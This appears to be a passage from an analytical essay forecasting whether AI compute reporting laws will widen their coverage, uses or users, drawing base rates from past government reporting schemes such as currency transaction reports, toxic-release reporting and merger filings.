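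But the draft bill probably has a second test. Anthropic based the bill on a framework that, according to Baker Botts, covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. If the bill keeps that test, a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget is exempt however cheap compute becomes. Sacks would then be wrong about most of Silicon Valley, unless Congress later removed the test. The revenue test does far more to protect small firms than the exponent the two sides are arguing about. But legislators do change such thresholds. California raised its own revenue threshold fivefold within a single session, and a later legislature could lower it just as fast.

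### Expansion or upkeep

If a regulator lowers a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the change counts as an expansion under the codebook because it adds developers the old text left out. Supporters of the change might object that they are only maintaining the law. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold misses models it was meant to cover.

Lowering a compute threshold doesn't necessarily widen what it covers. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023, when the Biden order set that figure as its reporting threshold, would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. A threshold of 10^25 in late 2026 would then cover roughly the same abilities as the original did.

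However, legislators may have meant to cover whichever models are most advanced at the time, as SB 53 suggests. It requires the Department of Technology to keep "frontier model" applied to models "at the frontier", and its preamble mentions not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Under this reading, if the best models grow to 10^27 operations, upkeep means raising the threshold, and leaving it unchanged lets the law spread to models behind the frontier. CSIS mentions both possibilities. Lowering the threshold in 2026 could also be upkeep under this reading if, as McCandlish's claim suggests, many of the best models are now below 10^26.

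The coder needs to choose a measure before anyone changes a threshold, because otherwise each side will choose the one that suits it. The simplest is probably the number of developers covered on three dates: when the law began, just before the change and just after. For example, a law might cover eight developers at first, then lose five as their methods improve and they fall below the threshold. If a lower threshold brings the number back to eight, the change is upkeep. If it brings the number to 25, the change is a major expansion, because the number has more than doubled since the law began. Either way, the researcher records the change in the table and reports the rate with and without the cases marked as upkeep.

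On Epoch's figures, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have raised the number of models covered from three to about 18. Counting models instead of developers could mislead, though, because one company can train several models and a revenue test would exclude some developers.

The number of models a law covers can also rise with no change to its text. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch counted three in May 2026, so the 2027 projection looks high, but an increase is plausible. If the projected growth happens, California's law will cover many times more models than it did when the governor signed it, and only the coder's yearly tally of who is covered will show the change.

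### The count

The US order ran for about 1.2 years before it was revoked. By the end of November 2026, the EU's notification duty had been in force for about 1.3 years and California's law for about 0.9, while New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. That totals about 3.5 system-years, or 2.5 for compute reporting in the strict sense. None of these systems is known to have expanded its purpose, and one, the US order, has closed.

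By the rule of three, seeing no expansions in 3.5 system-years is compatible with any rate up to about 86% a year. At that rate, 58% of such laws would expand within their first twelve months, so the record does not rule out expansion being the normal result within a year. For the two strict cases, the limit is 120% a year. The record is not evidence that expansion is likely, either. If the true rate were 20% a year, half of all records this short would show no expansions, and at the invented registers' rate of 2.4%, 92% would.

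The single closure is just as uninformative. One closure in 3.5 system-years is a rate of 29% a year, but the 95% interval runs from under 1% to a rate at which most such laws would be gone within a year. The closure does fit Lewis's finding about agencies and a change of party in the White House. An executive order is also easier to revoke than a statute, so the closure is weak evidence of how long the other four will last.

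The list behind the count is also incomplete. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes extra safety duties for very large models, and its implementing decree also uses the 10^26 threshold. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of some models above that threshold. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. A count that left out rules that were soon withdrawn would repeat Kaufman's mistake, and a complete count would need to check other countries' laws in the same way.

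The five regimes aren't independent of one another either. The three state laws share a threshold that comes from the Biden order, and California's law was a model for the other two. CSIS found the same academics, campaigners and companies active on both sides of the Atlantic. If California widens its incident reports in 2027, New York and Illinois may well follow, and a researcher coding the cases would count three expansions with one main cause.

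With the EU, California, New York and Illinois all running reporting systems from 2027, the record will grow by only four system-years a year. If none of these systems expanded its purpose, it would take until about the middle of 2033 to show that the rate of expansion is below 10% a year, and longer if the states keep copying one another.

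## Choosing comparison cases and making a forecast

The record of compute reporting laws is so short that it fits almost any rate of expansion. A forecast has to take its starting rate from older systems, and that rate depends on which systems are chosen. Comparison with police DNA databases suggests that compute reporting will expand, while comparison with merger filings suggests that it mostly won't.

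### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many groups, and each group can have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a successful tournament forecaster, illustrates it with the question of how long Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Other dictators seem more relevant, especially those of small nuclear states who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is the only member of that narrower group.

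The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing comparison cases affects nearly every account of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. In his view, conditional probabilities are basic. For a register, these would include the probability that it expands given that the police run it, or given that companies file the reports. This leaves open which of these probabilities should guide a decision.

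*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem shrinks for anyone making many predictions at once, but that statistical tools can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million car policies can check which groupings of drivers predicted claims well, but a legislator forecasting one law can't run a similar check.

### The outside view

Despite this problem, there is good evidence that comparing a case with similar ones works better than reasoning from its details alone. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) found that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. One of their examples is a project to write a school curriculum in Israel, quoted in the web post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. The team members guessed that they would need another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked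 the team's curriculum expert about similar projects. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. The team finished about eight years later.

Kahneman and Lovallo call a forecast from the details of a case the inside view, and a forecast from similar cases the outside view. In their standard example, an expert on a curriculum project recalled similar teams from memory, so even this example may have a selection problem. If he found abandoned projects easier to forget, his estimate that 40% of teams had failed to finish was too low. That hardly mattered, because his own team expected to finish within 30 months and the other teams had taken at least seven years. Critics and defenders of compute reporting may be disagreeing about whether the chance of its purpose expanding is 10% or 30%, and an error of memory could easily be that large.

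Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. A later copy of the paper (2013) gives figures for cost overruns in one class, where 40% of projects overran by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. A planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending would therefore add 32% to the budget. This works because all the projects are finished and someone recorded their outcomes, which isn't true of surveillance systems.

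The most common complaint about the method is that people choose the reference class that suits them. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the result "reference class tennis". One person forecasts the effects of the internet from the invention of agriculture, another from television, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Dwarkesh Patel and Scott Alexander do the same when one cites the phone records programme and the other cites prescription databases.

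In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo objects that people now use "outside view" for all sorts of things, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts and a feeling that something sounds too weird to be true. The label gives these methods the good reputation of reference class forecasting without its data. He likes reference classes but wants people to name the method they are using. When the sample is small and the similarities are weak, he calls the method "analogy". By that standard, the comparison of six schemes below is an analogy, even though it includes numbers.

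Forecasters can make it harder to pick cases that fit the forecast they want by deciding which features matter before looking at how the cases turned out, and by using several reference classes. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice to look at the statistics of more than one class and think further if they conflict.

### How compute reporting resembles past surveillance

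Five features seem likely to affect whether a reporting system expands.

In choosing comparison cases for compute reporting, whom a report describes matters more than who files it. Compute reports come from companies, but a company's report can still contain data on individuals, as most of the notorious surveillance systems do. American banks, for example, must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer deals in more than $10,000 of cash in a day, and the report contains the customer's name, address and taxpayer number. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, 327 law enforcement agencies can search these reports directly. A developer's notice about its own model names hardly anyone the police might be looking for. Compute reporting would look much more like CTRs if cloud companies had to report on their customers.

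There are also very few reporting companies, perhaps a few dozen worldwide. A short list is less useful to other agencies, and a handful of large companies can organise against a rule they dislike. Banks lobby hard too, though they are far more numerous. The American Bankers Association complains that its members file 20 million currency transaction reports a year and wants the reporting threshold raised to at least $30,000.

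The reports contain trade secrets rather than personal secrets, so companies have a reason to sue if officials share the data. But details of a company's training run are very valuable to competitors and foreign spies, and possibly to a government that wants to help its own AI companies.

An official can easily change what a law covers by editing one number in a technical threshold, but coverage can also change when the number stays the same. The Treasury set the threshold for currency transaction reports at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. A fixed compute threshold could likewise cover more AI models as training gets cheaper. GAO also found that law enforcement agencies had used the government's main search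 portal to look up only about 5.4% of the reports filed in the decade to 2023, so a database can cover many people without officials using most of it.

National security makes expansion more likely, because intelligence agencies have a plausible reason to want the data and can use it in secret. The risk seems greater in the United States, where the first compute reporting scheme relied on a defence law, than in the EU, where national security is the member states' responsibility.

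### Six schemes in which organisations report to government

The following schemes resemble compute reporting in at least the first of these features, because organisations do the reporting.

- Cash transactions. Treasury rules have required CTRs since 1972, for use in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. Casinos had to file them from 1985, and in 2001 the Patriot Act added intelligence and counterterrorism as purposes and opened the data to intelligence agencies. The Treasury also narrowed the scheme in the 1990s by letting banks exempt more of their regular business customers.
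- Toxic releases. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, a 1986 US law made factories report the toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the results. Federal sites had to report from 1993, and the Environmental Protection Agency nearly doubled the list of chemicals in 1994 and added seven industries in 1997. A 2006 rule let more factories file a shorter form, but Congress reversed it in 2009.
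- Mergers. Since 1978 companies planning a large merger have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait. Congress more than tripled the size threshold in 2000, and courts ruled in 1985 that the agencies could not hand the filings to state attorneys general. In 2025 Washington and Colorado began requiring companies to send those officials copies directly.
- Company ownership. From January 2024 most small companies in the United States had to tell the Treasury who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies, which cut the expected number of reporters from about 32 million to roughly 12,000 foreign firms.
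- Chemical plant security. From 2007 sites holding dangerous chemicals reported them to the Department of Homeland Security, which ranked the sites by terrorism risk. After a fertiliser plant exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, the department compared its list with environmental records to find sites that had failed to report. The scheme lapsed in July 2023, when the Senate did not renew it.
- Nuclear material. Since the early 1970s plant operators have reported their uranium and plutonium to national authorities, which declare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the agency's members agreed a protocol in 1997 that added uranium mines, research and equipment makers for countries that sign it. North Korea left the system in 2003, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

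The table codes the first widening of each kind and any narrowing.

| Scheme | Running | Wider coverage | New use | New agencies | Narrowing or closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transactions | 1972 to now | 1985 | 2001 | 2001 at the latest | More exemptions in the 1990s |
| Toxic releases | 1986 to now | 1993 at the latest | Open-ended | Public from the start | Shorter form, 2006 to 2009 |
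| Mergers | 1978 to now | None | None known | 2025 | Threshold raised in 2000 |
| Company ownership | 2024 to now | None | None known | None known | Domestic companies exempt from 2025 |
| Chemical plant security | 2007 to 2023 | None | None known | None known | Lapsed in 2023 |
| Nuclear material | 1972 to now | 1997 | None known | None known | North Korea 2003, Iran 2021 |

All six cases have narrowed somewhere at some point, which readers of the literature on function creep would not expect. Comparing chemical sites with environmental records is a minor expansion because it added a kind of data, but it fits none of the three columns. It resembles the search for undeclared training runs, since officials needed a list kept by someone else to find companies that hadn't come forward.

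These six schemes are hand-picked, and anyone picking them would already know roughly how they turned out. Two are familiar partly because the government cut one back and let the other lapse. A different six could easily look worse. For American schemes, the records of the White House budget office, OMB, offer a better list. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, federal agencies need OMB's approval before collecting the same information from ten or more people or companies. They must renew each approval at least every three years, and OMB publishes the history. A researcher could draw 200 company forms at random from an old inventory and trace what happened to them afterward, though the inventory might not include a duty that covered fewer than ten developers.

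### Three forecast questions

The question "Will compute reporting expand?" is too vague to score. The three questions below concern the EU's notification duty, the only compute reporting law in the strict sense now in effect. Each uses the law as of 1 January 2027 as its baseline and resolves on 31 December 2031.

- Wider coverage: will an EU legal act have taken effect that lowers the threshold of 10^25 operations or makes another group of companies, such as cloud providers, report? The EU's *Official Journal* settles it. Designating a single model below the threshold doesn't count, and neither does growth in the number of models above it. A lower threshold counts even if its supporters call it upkeep, but whoever resolves the question should record the number of developers covered before and after.
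- New uses: will a public document show that officials have used the notified information, or gained legal authority to use it, for something other than supervising AI models under the AI Act? Tax, export control, competition cases, criminal investigations and intelligence would all count. Published statistics would not.
- New agencies: will a public body that had no right to the notifications at the baseline date have gained standing access to them? A legal act, a written agreement or an official statement must name the body. A single request doesn't count, and neither does reading the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission has to publish.

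If the EU repeals the duty before any of these things happens, all three resolve "no".

The forecast also needs a rule for temporary measures, and a sensible one is to count them once they have run for more than twelve months, including renewals. For example, FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that runs the CTR system, can order extra reports in a particular area for up to 180 days. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* explains that the bureau has used this power along the Mexican border since early 2025, renewing the orders each time. The current order requires money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, to report cash transactions from $1,000. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order* describes the March 2026 version, which covered parts of four states. By September, the order covered only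 places in Texas and New Mexico.

### Starting figures from four classes

The five-year chances for the six schemes are calculated in the same way as the ten-year rates. Counting each scheme until its first widening of coverage, its closure or the end of November 2026, whichever came first, gives 13 + 7 + 48 + 3 + 16 + 25 = 112 system-years. Three schemes widened their coverage, so the rate is 2.7% a year and the five-year chance is 1 − exp(−5 × 3/112), or about 13%. The count for new uses leaves out the toxic-release scheme, because its founding law allowed "other similar purposes". The remaining schemes had one event in 150 system-years, which gives a five-year chance of 3%. For new agencies, there were two events in 149 system-years, which gives 6%, or 3% if the state merger laws count as separate systems. Closures barely affect any of these figures, because there was only one in about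 215 system-years.

The rate of expansion among the EU's six central databases depends heavily on what counts as expansion. Within five years of their founding laws, three of the six (50%) acquired a further purpose, police identity checks, though all three did so through the same 2019 package. The officers making those checks are also new users. None of the six appears to have added a new group of people within five years, so the rule of succession gives an estimated rate of 1/8, or 13%, for that kind of expansion.

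A third class is the American states' DNA databases. By June 2013 they had run for about 20 years on average, and 28 of the 50 states were taking samples from at least some people they arrested. If states began doing this at a steady rate, the rate was about 4% a year, or 19% over five years. The rate for expansions of any kind must be higher, because many states had already extended their databases to more kinds of convicted offender.

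The most similar comparison class is compute reporting itself, which has had no expansions in 2.5 system-years. From that record, Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of an expansion within five years, but nearly all of that figure comes from the formula's starting assumption.

| Comparison class | Wider coverage | New uses | New agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six company reporting schemes | 13% (3% to 32%) | 3% (0% to 17%) | 6% (1% to 22%) |
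| EU's six databases | 13% | 50% | 50% |
| State DNA databases | 19% or more | not counted | not counted |
| Compute reporting so far | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The 95% intervals in brackets account only for chance, not for how the six schemes were picked, which is probably the larger source of error.

### Combining the classes

The choice of class hardly affects the forecast for coverage if we set aside the last row, which is mostly assumption. For new uses, the classes differ by a factor of about fifteen, so Kahneman's advice to think more applies. The most likely explanation is that the European databases identify people. A police officer with a suspect's fingerprints can use a visa database, but can't do much with a notice that a company trained a large model. The CTR system, the only one of the five schemes counted that acquired a new use, also identifies people. This suggests giving the six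 schemes most of the weight.

A forecaster might therefore put an 80% chance on compute reporting behaving like the company schemes and 20% on it behaving like a database of people, perhaps because cloud companies end up reporting on their customers. The chance of new uses is then

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 13%

The same weights give about 15% for new agencies. They give 13% for wider coverage, using 16% for databases of people, the midpoint between the European and American figures. With equal weights, the chance rises to about 27% for new uses and 28% for new agencies, but only to 14% for wider coverage.

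Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which would reduce the 13% for new uses to 6%. That method makes sense for combining estimates from several people who each know something different. Here the uncertainty is about which class applies, so the ordinary average is correct.

The three outcomes can happen together, as when the Patriot Act gave the cash reports new purposes and new users at once. The chance of at least one by the end of 2031 would be 36% if they were independent and 15% if they always happened together. About 25% seems reasonable, with a wide margin either way. These figures cover only expansions that become public. If half of new uses stay secret, the true chance of a new use is closer to 25% than 13%.

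### What should change the forecast

Formal proposals are the most obvious evidence, but many fail. In October 2026 FinCEN withdrew two proposals for reports on cryptocurrency, from 2020 and 2023, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules*. The 2020 proposal would have made banks collect details of people who were not their customers. In November FinCEN dropped a third plan, which would have required identifying information for much smaller cross-border payments (Keely, 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

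Suppose the Commission proposes to lower the threshold. If such a proposal appears in 80% of the futures in which coverage widens and 20% of those in which it doesn't, it multiplies the odds by four and raises the forecast from 13% to 37%. If abandoned proposals are more common, and 50% of the futures without wider coverage include one, the forecast rises only to 19%. Both inputs are guesses, but estimating them helps a forecaster avoid treating a proposal as if it were already law.

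The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which makes widening easier than it was for most of the older schemes. But the number of models above 10^25 operations is likely to keep growing, and if the Commission wants to reduce paperwork, it may well raise the threshold instead. These considerations roughly cancel, so the forecast can stay at 13% for now. The forecaster should revisit it when the Commission reports on its review of the Act, which is due by August 2029.

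The chance of new uses should rise a lot if a law makes cloud companies report on their customers, because that would move the system towards the class with the 50% rate. It should also rise if officials start asking for records that developers only have to keep. American banks had to keep details of international transfers long before 2026. Then FinCEN ordered banks in two Minnesota counties to hand over the records they already had to keep on transfers of $3,000 or more, to look for fraud against child nutrition programmes (National Law Review, *FinCEN Order on Suspected Minnesota Fraud Takes Effect*, 2026). The AI Act likewise makes developers keep documents that state their training compute, which officials can request.

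A serious AI incident in Europe should raise all three figures, since expansions cluster around crises. Court rulings against sharing should lower the figure for new agencies, because the 1985 merger cases seem to have kept state officials out for forty years. Years without an expansion should lower the figures only slowly, because three more of them would be likely whether the true rate is 1% or 10% a year.

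### Objection: a rare expansion can be the one that matters

A critic could accept all these figures but object that most expansions are routine, and that the fear is of a single terrible one, such as a government using the register to take control of AI companies. Flyvbjerg himself concedes that the outside view may fail to predict extreme outcomes without precedent.

None of the six schemes is known to have expanded in a way that comes close to this, in about 215 system-years. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 1.4% a year, or nearly 7% over five years. A critic who thinks the harm would be a hundred times the law's value would favor the law only if the chance of that harm were below 1%. To show that the five-year chance was that low, a researcher would need about 1,500 system-years with no such event. No list of comparable schemes is likely to be long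 enough soon, so counting cases can't reassure this critic.

Only the harm that the law adds should count against it. A government determined to control AI companies has other means, such as the Defense Production Act and the supply chain power that Patel cites. The Biden administration set up compute reporting without a new statute. If nine out of ten such governments would do the same damage with or without a reporting law, the law adds only a tenth of the harm, and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. A ready-made register might still make the abuse faster or more tempting, and nobody knows by how much. Limiting what the register contains answers the critic's worry better than a low base rate does, because a register that never holds customers' data can't be used against them.

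### Objection: officials' incentives are better evidence than counts

Someone who knows how agencies work may see no need for a list of past schemes. Officials want more data, using an existing database is cheaper than building one, and few people notice when it gains another user. On this view, six schemes with a handful of events should barely change a forecast based on incentives. *Multitudinous outside views* gives this some support. It predicts that in difficult fields, combining causal understanding with reference classes will do better than using reference classes alone.

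Another reason to take this objection seriously is that much of the evidence for the outside view comes from people forecasting their own projects, who tend to be too hopeful. The evidence shows that inside knowledge misleads planners, but it is less clear that such knowledge misleads critics of a law, who are not forecasting a project of their own.

But officials' incentives also explain the opposite result. The Treasury, which controls the cash reports, has been cutting reporting duties in 2025 and 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel in September 2026 that the administration was moving towards relaxing banks' transaction reporting, according to Hill's *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (2026). In the same two years, the Treasury also ordered extra reports about the Mexican border and Minnesota. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial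 Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a single proposal that would reduce how often banks must ask corporate customers who owns them, and would also confirm that banks may ask about the owners' immigration status.

These officials want data that serves the government's current priorities and are willing to give up the rest, especially when companies complain about the cost. This explains their incentives better than "agencies always want more", and it helps with compute reporting, where a forecaster should ask which priorities a list of training runs could serve. But to reach a probability, the forecaster also needs to estimate how often priorities change in the relevant direction, and that estimate has to come from counting past cases.

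Incentives are most useful for choosing the comparison class. The 80% weight on company schemes above assumes that incentives lead officials to reuse data about identifiable people more readily than data about firms. A researcher could test this with the OMB inventory by first writing down the prediction, then sampling forms about individuals and forms about companies and comparing how quickly each group gained new uses. If there were no difference, the 80% weight would be unjustified, and the forecast for new uses would need to go up.
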